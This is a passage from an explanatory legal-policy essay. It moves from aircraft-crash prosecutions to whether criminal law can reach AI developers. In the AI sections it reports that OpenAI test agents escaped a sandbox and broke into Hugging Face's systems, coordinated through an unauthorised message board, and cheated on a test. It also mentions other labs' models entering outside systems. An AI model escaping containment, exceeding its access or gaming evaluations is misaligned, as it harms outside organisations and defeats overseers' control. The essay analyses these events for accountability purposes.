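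Other relatives wanted a public trial, charges against former Boeing officials and heavier financial penalties, according to Fortune (2025). Catherine Berthet, whose daughter Camille died in the Ethiopian crash, said the government was telling the public that "big companies are above the law and justice", Manufacturing Dive reported. Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the same crash, said prosecutors had abandoned "any pretense to seek justice", according to KSL's *Justice Department reaches deal with Boeing to allow planemaker to avoid prosecution*.

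The opponents' lawyers told the court that most families were against the deal. The prosecutors' figures do not disprove this, since 110 is about 32% of 346 and includes people who merely did not object. But relatives who said nothing may not have opposed the deal, and nobody seems to have published a full count.

Prosecutors could not give one group a quick end to the case and the other a trial, but they could have avoided making the second fund depend on the dismissal. Berthet complained that the agreement suggested families could be "bribed". That complaint is harsh on people who wanted the case to end, but without the condition, it would have been clearer what the families thought of the settlement itself.

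The flight 447 families disagreed too, even after a conviction. Relatives listened in silence as a judge read out the names of the dead, many of whom shared surnames, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Danièle Lamy, who leads the French victims' association, said that "justice has absolutely been done". But Nelson Faria Marinho, who heads a Brazilian association and also lost his son, was not satisfied and wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Air France 2009 crash verdict sparks mixed emotions among families*. The court could not have imposed prison sentences because the only defendants were the two companies.

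### The people who pay the fine

Critics of corporate prosecution object that a fine falls on shareholders and perhaps on staff, most of whom did nothing wrong. Delay makes this worse, because someone who bought Airbus shares in 2025 will bear part of a fine for what the company failed to do before June 2009.

Shareholders benefit when a company saves money on safety, and they can lose no more than they invested. If they did not bear the cost of a crash, more of it would fall on the victims' families, who are at least as innocent. This is a good argument for making companies compensate families, but a weaker one for fines, which go to the state. Boeing may not claim a tax deduction or reimbursement for the remaining $243.6 million penalty, so its shareholders cannot pass the cost on to taxpayers or an insurer.

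A better defence of prosecution is that much of what relatives value costs shareholders little. A fine of €225,000 hardly affects an investor in Airbus, yet Lamy considered the conviction a victory. A duty to improve training costs money, but the shareholders end up owning a safer airline. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to keep fines modest and to put more of the money into compensation and reform. It is stronger for staff, who may suffer from a convicted company's bad reputation even if they warned their managers about the problem.

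### The managers who are never tried

Marinho's complaint is also common among the Boeing families. A 2021 statement on the website of Clifford Law Offices, an American firm that represents crash victims, said that the individuals who committed the fraud were "protected by Boeing's money" and that documents showing what had really happened would stay secret.

Prosecutors can charge a company's managers as well as the company, but charges against individuals have mostly failed. In the five cases above, no individual's conviction is reported to have survived, although two SabreTech employees, five people charged over the Concorde crash and Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX stood trial. In France, the law of 2000 also protects managers who were careless but contributed only indirectly to a death. If prosecutors had been unable to charge companies, they would usually have won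 no convictions.

A settlement with the company can help prosecutors reach individuals. Boeing's requires it to disclose what it knows about the conduct of its present and former directors, officers and employees, and to use its best efforts to make them available for interviews. But no senior Boeing manager has gone on trial. The objection to such settlements is strongest in a case like this, where prosecutors accept an account limited to two employees and no court tests whether more senior people were involved.

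### Where the seventeen years went

Air France and Airbus were convicted almost 17 years after the crash. Lamy urged both companies not to appeal and to stop what she called "procedural harassment", according to Insurance Journal. Relatives grow old and die during a case this long, and by the end the airline has usually changed its aircraft, training and managers.

Appeals account for less of the delay than one might expect. The dates published by the Cour d'appel de Paris divide the case as follows:

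| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Crash to the investigating judges' dismissal, August 2019 | 10 years 3 months |
| Dismissal to the acquittal, April 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Acquittal to the conviction, May 2026 | 3 years 1 month |

The two trials together lasted only about four months. Finding the flight recorders took almost two years, but the safety investigators published their final report in 2012. The judges then took another seven years to decide against a trial. A deadline for that decision would have saved more time than restricting the companies' right to appeal.

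Some criminal cases have produced results sooner. A court sentenced SabreTech just over four years after the ValuJet crash, and Boeing signed its first agreement with prosecutors 22 months after the Ethiopian crash. Boeing's was the fastest of these results, but prosecutors negotiated it without telling the families, who then spent five years contesting it. Suing is not always quicker. The Stumo and Ryan families waited seven years for their verdicts.

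### Whether prosecutors get in the way of safety investigators

On 17 October 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation issued its *Joint Resolution Regarding Criminalization of Aviation Accidents* with the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, the French air and space academy, and an international organisation for air traffic control providers. By January 2010 associations of regional airlines, maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and accident investigators had signed it too.

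The signatories argued that investigators depend on people being willing to explain their own mistakes. A witness who fears prosecution may stay silent, and if investigators miss a cause as a result, the same accident can happen again. They concluded that prosecution is neither an effective deterrent nor in the public interest, except for sabotage and "willful or particularly egregious reckless misconduct", and that regulators and civil courts should deal with everything else.

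The danger is real, but the resolution contains little evidence of how often it happens. It lists nine criminal cases but no investigation that failed because a witness refused to speak. Its summary of the ValuJet case mentions that nearly all the charges failed, but leaves out SabreTech's conviction for failing to train its staff. Kenneth Quinn, who chaired the working group behind the resolution, writes in AeroSafety World's *Criminalization* (2007) that the people it consulted included vice-presidents of Airbus, Boeing and Air France. Prosecutors later charged all three companies. The accident investigators' support for the resolution is more persuasive, because they are the ones who would lose the evidence.

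SabreTech employees gave safety investigators frank and damaging accounts of the missing caps and unread work cards. The investigators finished their report two years before the federal indictment, and the employees may not have expected to face charges when they spoke. A mechanic interviewed after a later crash would know that SabreTech employees had been charged, and might be less frank.

The risk should be smaller if prosecutors charge only the company, as they did over flight 447. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed that conviction and said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it should strengthen a safety culture based on openness and shared experience. The union had an interest in moving blame away from the crew, but its members are also among the people the resolution was meant to protect. This argument is weaker in the United States, where the company's guilt usually depends on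 an employee's crime, so witnesses who incriminate the company may also incriminate themselves.

The signatories also wanted to keep official accident reports from being used directly in court, because a technical cause is not the same as a legal one. They complained that prosecutors' experts are often less well trained than the official investigators, but keeping the reports out would make courts rely more on those experts. It would make more sense to protect what witnesses tell investigators in confidence and let courts use the recorder data and physical evidence.

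Under the resolution's exceptions, prosecutors could still have charged Boeing, since its employees' deception was deliberate. A case against SabreTech's managers for recklessness might also have qualified. The French negligence cases would not have qualified, so the flight 447 families would have had to rely on regulators and civil claims. The Stumo trial shows the weakness of that alternative, because Boeing kept its conduct from the jury by accepting liability.

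## Which existing laws could reach a frontier AI developer

In each of the air crash cases, the company's guilt depended on what people had done or failed to do, such as misleading a regulator or not training staff. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using software tools, often for hours without further instructions. According to OpenAI, nobody at the company intended the agents to break in, so the intrusion is a good test of whether existing criminal law could apply to a frontier AI developer. No court has found that OpenAI committed a crime, and several of the situations below are hypothetical.

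### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. It ran the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

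From 8 July the agents exploited a flaw in a service that supplied software to the sandbox, and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, using weaknesses in those systems and login details that other people had left exposed online, and copied some private data and code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it connected this activity with Hugging Face and stopped the tests, and it told the public on 21 July.

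Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

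The investigators covered a period that OpenAI had defined and focused on the agents. A prosecutor would be at least as interested in what OpenAI's managers had heard about earlier incidents, and could subpoena their messages.

### An act without a guilty person

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, sets out the Act's main offences (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). They include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and either obtaining information from it or recklessly causing damage.

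Much of the first offence would be easy to prove from OpenAI's own report. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and took information. Finding exposed login details did not give them permission to use them. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would certainly be committing a crime.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the same point at a Senate hearing. He said the published accounts "would read like a criminal indictment" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

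But Ohm's substitution also adds a person who meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, which the real case lacks. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thinks an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

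Respondeat superior makes an American company liable for its employees' crimes, but software is not an employee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and that AI does not have intent in the conventional legal sense. In the Hugging Face case, the agents did what the statute prohibits, but no employee is known to have intended it. A court may therefore have no crime to attribute to OpenAI.

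The collective-knowledge doctrine would not solve this problem, because combining what OpenAI's employees knew would not create an intention that none of them had.

### Why the recklessness clause may not help

Cohen and colleagues think that a prosecutor could use the offence of recklessly causing damage. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly ran a risk when it told highly capable models to exploit software, switched off safeguards and left the models a restricted connection to the outside world. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that existing statutes could apply to a company that tested its agents recklessly.

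The wording of the clause makes this difficult, because the access must be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The clause fits a hacker who deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it. A developer that carelessly lets its agents escape, by contrast, was careless about the access itself.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which he describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers. The recklessness clause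 covers people who, like him, intend the access but misjudge the damage.

In two civil cases under the same statute, the company also intended its software to operate in someone else's computer. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that the company sent deliberately but that unintentionally damaged a car. In March 2026 another court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop, as Wu (2026) describes. Perplexity offered the agent for that kind of use. These cases suggest that a company can be liable for what its software does in someone else's computer, but only if people at the company wanted the software to be there.

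Transferred intent would not help a prosecutor who argued that OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers and that they merely broke into the wrong ones. American courts sometimes transfer a defendant's intention from the intended target to the actual one, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. But that shot was criminal from the start, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test systems and so had no criminal intention to transfer.

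Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these intrusions under the present statute. English law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the English computer-misuse statute dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

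### What would change if managers had ignored warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and found that agents in a hacking test were communicating and moving around the network through the service that supplied their software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

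On 5 July, after that service had failed, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

Axios concludes from the technical report, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

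An American prosecutor could rely on what an on-call engineer knew, so the leaders' ignorance would protect the company less than it would in England or France.

Staff shut down a compromised service and repaired it, so they were not indifferent to the danger. But the same kind of test started again two days after they had found agents in control of that service. This might be negligence, but it would be recklessness only if somebody realised that the agents could reach other companies' computers and unjustifiably let the test go ahead anyway. OpenAI's report does not describe anyone making that decision.

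The table shows how a case under section 1030 might change on different assumptions. Only the first row is close to OpenAI's own account.

| Assumption | Level of fault | Likely result under section 1030 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw warning signs but did not realise that agents might enter other companies' systems | Negligence at most | No offence, because nobody intended the access |
| A manager realised that they might, and let the test continue | Recklessness | Probably no offence, because the access must be intentional |
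| A manager thought it highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out | Possibly knowledge, because courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge | Arguable |
| A manager learned that agents were inside another company's systems and chose to let them carry on | Intention | A much stronger case, because an employee had adopted the access |

OpenAI's dates do not match the last row. It first noticed the activity that led it to Hugging Face on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

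The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that the first developer whose agents carried out such an intrusion could say it had not known they were capable of it, but that no developer could say so after a second or third incident. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar intrusions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also told California it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

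A simple calculation supports Kajunju. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, and in each there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent breaks into another company's systems. The chance of at least one break-in is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%

The developer could therefore be practically certain that an intrusion would happen, even though any one test would very probably be safe. But large companies can predict many kinds of wrongdoing this way. An airline with thousands of mechanics can be almost sure that one of them will sign this year for work he has not done, and nobody would say the airline intended it. Just Security explains that acting knowingly generally means being aware of the facts that make one's conduct criminal. Being aware of a general rate is not enough, so Kajunju's argument is more convincing as a case for recklessness, but section 1030 does not punish recklessness about access.

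Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record why they made each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it, and what they relied on to contain the model. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It could also become the prosecution's best evidence if it shows that somebody described the danger accurately and a manager went ahead with no good answer to it.

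### Treating algorithms like employees

*Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes a way to close the attribution gap. A company would be liable for an algorithm as it is for a human employee, if it substantially controlled the algorithm and substantially benefited from it. Prosecutors could then use existing rules.

OpenAI would probably count as the employer of the agents in the Hugging Face case. It trained them, decided when they ran, could switch them off and wanted the test results. Ohm's word-swapping exercise would then come close to describing the law. It would not matter that the agents had ignored the limits of the test, just as a company today is not excused because its employee disobeyed a standing order.

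The requirement that an employee intend to benefit the company would be harder to meet. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of what its models could do, and the agents were trying to trick the scoring system. An employee who cheats in a company exam is usually helping himself against his employer's interests. A prosecutor would answer that the agents had no salary or career to protect and were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them.

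A court would also have to decide what an agent intended and knew. The reasoning that agents often write as they work would be useful evidence, but it may not reveal everything that influenced their actions. The inquiry could also become awkward. Anthropic disclosed that its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after the company had told the models that they had no internet access. If a model's beliefs counted in law, a defence lawyer could argue that these models mistook real computers for part of the test and were therefore innocent. Developers would then have a reason to tell every model that nothing it encounters is real, even though this would protect only the developers.

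Another objection to Diamantis's proposal comes from Arlen's work on companies that avoid looking for their own offences. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing its test records after OpenAI's announcement. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything and might never have learned of the intrusions otherwise. A rule that made Anthropic automatically guilty of whatever it found would punish it for looking, unless developers that search and report could expect much more leniency.

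Diamantis's proposal is still attractive because it removes an odd advantage of automation. A company could be guilty if an employee broke into a competitor's computers to finish a job it gave him, but it may not be if an AI agent did the same thing. But courts would need to adopt the rule, or a legislature pass it, before anyone could use it against a developer.

### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered the more radical possibility of punishing an AI itself when it causes harm and no person behind it is criminally at fault. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, so they argued that a coherent theory of punishing AI was possible too. But they rejected the idea because it would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the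 criminal law that applies to people, and wider civil liability.

That conclusion fits the Hugging Face case. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and running the research model, and it moved the affected versions into restricted storage. A court that convicted the model could do little more to it. The model has no money to pay a fine or compensate Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have to make any payment.

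Punishing an AI model is also less like punishing a company than it looks. If punishing a company works, it is because the people who own and run the company want to avoid further punishment. Losing a model as a punishment might affect its developer in the same way, but a court could achieve that more directly by punishing the developer.

### Which laws carry criminal penalties

The laws in the table can already apply to a frontier AI developer, except New York's RAISE Act, which can apply from January 2027. The general federal maximum fine for a felony is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offense, whichever is higher.

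| Law | What it covers | Criminal? | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030 | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation | Yes, and victims can also sue | General federal maximum |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, section 371 | Agreeing to obstruct a federal agency by deceit, as in the Boeing case | Yes | General federal maximum |
| False statements, section 1001 | Knowingly and wilfully lying to the federal government about something important | Yes | General federal maximum |
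| Wire fraud, section 1343 | Deceiving people electronically to obtain money or property | Yes | General federal maximum |
| French involuntary manslaughter | Negligently causing a death | Yes | €225,000 |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting certain serious incidents, and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
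| EU AI Act, article 101 | Breaches of the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models | No, an administrative fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws written specifically for AI therefore carry civil or administrative penalties, and the criminal offences are all in general laws. The penalties in the AI laws can still be severe. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is €900 million, or 4,000 times the French fine for manslaughter.

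The coverage of these laws may matter more than their penalties. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The statute's definition of a reportable incident includes losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the intrusion. A rule that requires reports of only the worst outcomes is of limited use for preventing them. Airlines and manufacturers had reports of frozen pitot probes for years before flight 447 because they also recorded incidents in which everyone landed safely.

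The attribution gap is much smaller for offences based on negligence. Suppose AI agents escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's computers in Lyon, and a patient died. A French prosecutor would not have to show that the agents intended anything or that they counted as employees. Their role in the case would be the same as that of the metal strip that fell onto the runway in front of the Concorde. The court would ask whether an organ or representative of the developer had been negligent, for example by restarting a test after a serious warning, and whether that negligence had certainly contributed to the death. The contribution might be difficult to prove if the hospital had also neglected its security, although the developer's negligence would not have to be the only cause.

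Fraud charges avoid the gap differently, because people make the statements, but it is difficult to find a duty that requires a developer to tell the government anything. Boeing's pilots misled an FAA office that was deciding how much training the 737 MAX required. Few AI developers have needed a comparable federal decision before training or testing a model, so they have had fewer opportunities to obstruct one by lying. Prosecutors could still charge a developer with wire fraud for deceiving investors or customers about its safety tests, if they could prove that it did so to obtain the victims' money or property.

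### Inquiries, lawsuits and charges

In an inquiry, an authority collects information and may conclude that nothing unlawful happened. A civil lawsuit contains allegations that a court has not yet tested. A criminal charge is a prosecutor's formal accusation, and only a court can find the defendant guilty. The table lists the main official steps against OpenAI, none of which is a criminal charge or a finding.

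| Authority | Step | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida attorney general | Criminal investigation, from April 2026 | ChatGPT's conversation with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University | Inquiry |
| Florida attorney general | Lawsuit of 1 June 2026, with a further filing in September | Limits on OpenAI's development of frontier models | Civil allegations |
| Alabama attorney general | Investigation announced in August 2026 | Whether the Hugging Face intrusion involved a breach of consumer-protection law | Inquiry |
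| Senator Josh Hawley | Congressional inquiry, September 2026 | The Hugging Face intrusion | Inquiry |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry confirmed in September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Inquiry |
| Delaware Department of Justice | Subpoena, reported on 2 November 2026 | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face intrusion | Inquiry |
| California attorney general | Subpoena in October 2026, lawsuit on 16 November | Safety of OpenAI's testing and its public statements | Civil allegations |

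The only criminal investigation in the table concerns a chatbot's conversation with a user, not the behaviour of agents. *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (FOX 13 Tampa Bay) covers its start, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) covers the later civil case. Florida's attorney general has also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*).

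The Los Angeles Times reported that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion by 24 September. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. An executive order of June 2026 had already directed his office to prioritize section 1030 cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. But an order about priorities cannot change what counts as illegal access, so prosecutors would still need to prove intent.

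State authorities have moved faster, mostly under civil law. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the intrusion until it could show that it was able to control such tests. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but the research model escaped from an internal test and OpenAI never meant to release it. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) notes that Delaware had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure a year before sending the company a subpoena.

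California's case is the most developed. The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its work, letting agents enter other organisations' systems, and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects many people. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the intrusion "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

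The nuisance claim largely avoids the attribution gap because it concerns OpenAI's own testing practices. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer in this position to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for the lock, whatever the tiger intended. California also has to meet only the civil standard of proof, which requires showing that its claims are more likely true than not.

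The penalties that California wants are small if a court counts violations narrowly. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count the violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and reach a far larger sum. California has also asked the court to take away profits from the alleged misconduct and to order OpenAI to change how it works, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change how OpenAI works could matter more than the penalties, because a judge would then supervise the company on a continuing basis, as no judge does with Boeing.

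The federal inquiries also create a criminal risk that did not exist when the agents escaped. An employee who knowingly and wilfully gave the Federal Trade Commission or a congressional investigation false information about what managers knew could be guilty of an offence under section 1001, and so could the company under respondeat superior. As in the Boeing case, a prosecutor would then have evidence of a person's act and intention, and a written record, even if the intrusion itself was not a crime. Nothing suggests that anyone has given such false information.

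## What kind of offence and penalty would suit an AI developer

American hacking law may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it. A legislature could write a new offence for such cases, modelled on one of those used in air crash prosecutions: lying to a regulator, breaking a specific duty, or causing death by negligence. It could also follow British law on bribery and fraud, which makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent a crime by people who act for it.

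### A test report with four runs missing

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that switches circuits on a regional electricity network. Before the sale, it runs 200 tests of whether the agent stops when a human operator tells it to, and the agent fails four. The employee in charge of testing omits the four failures and reports that the agent passed all 196 tests. The developer sends the report to a government agency and to the network company. Eight months later, the agent ignores an instruction to stop and cuts off a town's power, and two people who depend on home ventilators die.

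The employee may have hidden the failures so that the launch would happen on time, or she may have thought that a fault in the test software caused them and that including them would be misleading. Her reason matters much more under some of the four designs than under others.

### Lying to a regulator

Under the Boeing design, prosecutors would charge the developer with deceiving the agency. They would have to prove that an employee knew the report was misleading and that it could affect an official decision. For a conspiracy charge like Boeing's, they would also have to prove that a second person agreed to the deception. The crime is complete once the deception takes place, so prosecutors could bring the charge even if the power never failed.

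The case is strong if the employee's messages show that she knew the failures were real. If she honestly believed the test software caused them, she was careless but did not lie, and the developer has a good defence.

A bigger difficulty is that the agency may have no decision to make, unlike the FAA office that Boeing's pilots misled. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards for AI. A developer that volunteers a false report may still break the general law on false statements. But if the agency had no power to refuse the model, prosecutors would struggle to show that the report could have influenced a decision.

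### Breaking a specific duty

SabreTech's one surviving conviction was for failing to train its staff. A comparable rule for AI could require developers to record and report every run of a safety test, and to explain why they consider any run invalid. The employee's theory about the test software would then go in the report for the agency to check, and would not excuse leaving out the runs.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the rule applied and that the developer broke it with the required level of fault, but not that the omission caused the outage or that anyone was hurt. Recklessness is a better standard than wilfulness, because a developer that had never taught its staff the rule could deny breaking it wilfully. The statute should also name the regulations it covers, since most of the SabreTech case failed because the statute and the regulations did not match.

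American law already has a similar offence in banking. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) points out that wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering is a federal crime, and that TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 concerned such a failure.

A company can obey a specific duty and still defeat its purpose. For example, the developer could run informal trials until the agent passed, and only then begin the official test. A conviction might also make no mention of the two deaths, just as SabreTech's made no mention of the 110 deaths in its case. A legislature could partly correct this by raising the maximum penalty when a breach contributes to a death.

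### Causing death by negligence

A French prosecutor would start with the deaths. The employee's honesty would matter less here, because discarding four failures without investigating them is careless whatever she believed. But she may be too junior to represent the company under French law. The prosecutor would then need to show that a director, or a manager with delegated powers, was negligent, for example by approving the release without asking for the raw results.

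The danger was easy to foresee. If the agent failed 2% of the time, independently on each occasion, and operators told it to stop 50 times a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be:

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

It would be harder to prove that the developer certainly caused the deaths. If the network company's managers would have refused an agent that failed once in 50 tests, the false report contributed to the deaths. If they would have bought it anyway, the false report made no difference, and the prosecutor would have to rely on the decision to release an agent with a known fault. The network company may also have been negligent in not providing a manual override, but that would not clear the developer.

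Causation could be easier to prove in an AI case than after an air crash. Investigators could rerun the agent with the missing safeguard in place, if the developer had kept the same version and a record of its inputs, whereas nobody can rerun flight 447 with better-trained co-pilots. If the safeguard stopped the agent in 998 of 1,000 reruns, a court could be practically certain that it would have prevented the outage. If it worked in only 600, the developer should probably be acquitted.

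The developer could also argue that it took normal care and that the failures look important only in hindsight. This offence does not apply until somebody dies.

### Failing to prevent a crime

Britain's newest failure-to-prevent offence, on fraud, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Walker Morris' *Failure to prevent fraud* (2025). It covers large organisations. The UK Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) explains that the offence applies when an employee, agent, subsidiary or other "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation.

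The company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* notes that the company must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

If the case had enough connection with the United Kingdom, this offence might already cover the test report. An employee who dishonestly hid the failures in order to win the sale would probably have committed fraud for her employer's benefit. The developer would then have to show, for instance, that a separate team compared its safety reports with the raw test records. Prosecutors could act before any outage. But if the employee had made an honest mistake, the developer would not have committed the offence, because there would have been no fraud to prevent.

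The British offences still require a guilty person, so they do not cover an agent that breaks into a computer on its own. Slabe proposes a version for AI without this requirement. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a test like OpenAI's would count. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

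The employee's state of mind would then be irrelevant to the charge. Once prosecutors had linked the agent to the outage, the developer would have to defend its precautions, and four uninvestigated failures would make that very difficult.

Slabe prefers this to treating the agent as an employee, as Diamantis suggests, partly because a company's safeguards make no difference to its guilt under respondeat superior. That is a good reason, but Slabe is too confident that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". If nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are, the developer must prove it met a standard that the jury may set only after seeing the harm. Also, if the threshold is high, an intrusion that causes little damage would not be an offence, even if it was the best warning of something worse.

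*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) addresses the missing intention differently, using an idea from Australian corporate law called systems intentionality, under which a court infers a company's state of mind from the systems it runs. If a developer releases an agent without safeguards, the court could infer that the developer intended the agent to have none. This inference works for a deliberate policy. But a testing system that lets one employee delete records of failed tests may simply be badly designed, and treating that as intention would blur the line between intention and negligence.

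| Design | What prosecutors must prove | Before anyone is hurt? | Developer's best defence | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a regulator | A knowing deception that could affect an official decision | Yes | The employee believed the report was fair | Depends on her messages and the agency's powers |
| Breaking a specific duty | A rule, a breach and the required fault | Yes | The rule did not require these runs, or the fault was only negligence | Strong, if the rule covers every run |
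| Causing death by negligence | Negligence that certainly contributed to a death | No | Normal care, or no certain causal link | Good on negligence, less certain on causation |
| Failing to prevent fraud (British law) | Fraud by someone acting for the company, for its benefit | Yes | Reasonable procedures, or no fraud | Strong only if she was dishonest |
| Failing to prevent AI harm (Slabe) | Harm above a threshold, caused by the company's system | Only if the threshold covers damage other than injury | Reasonable precautions | Strong, if two deaths meet the threshold |

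### Where the comparison with aviation breaks

A regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but the United States has no comparable approval for frontier AI models. This affects the evidence available to prosecutors as well as the offence of lying to a regulator, because certification produces records of what a manufacturer knew. In the invented case, the only record of the four failures might be on the developer's own computers.

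Aviation also has a more settled standard of care than AI development. A court can compare an airline's training with a compulsory syllabus and with what other airlines do. AI developers change their methods quickly, and a developer that follows the usual practice may still be running a serious risk if all developers test badly. Their published safety commitments could become part of the standard, but developers may then promise less. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) challenges the assumption that such commitments are unenforceable, and argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability.

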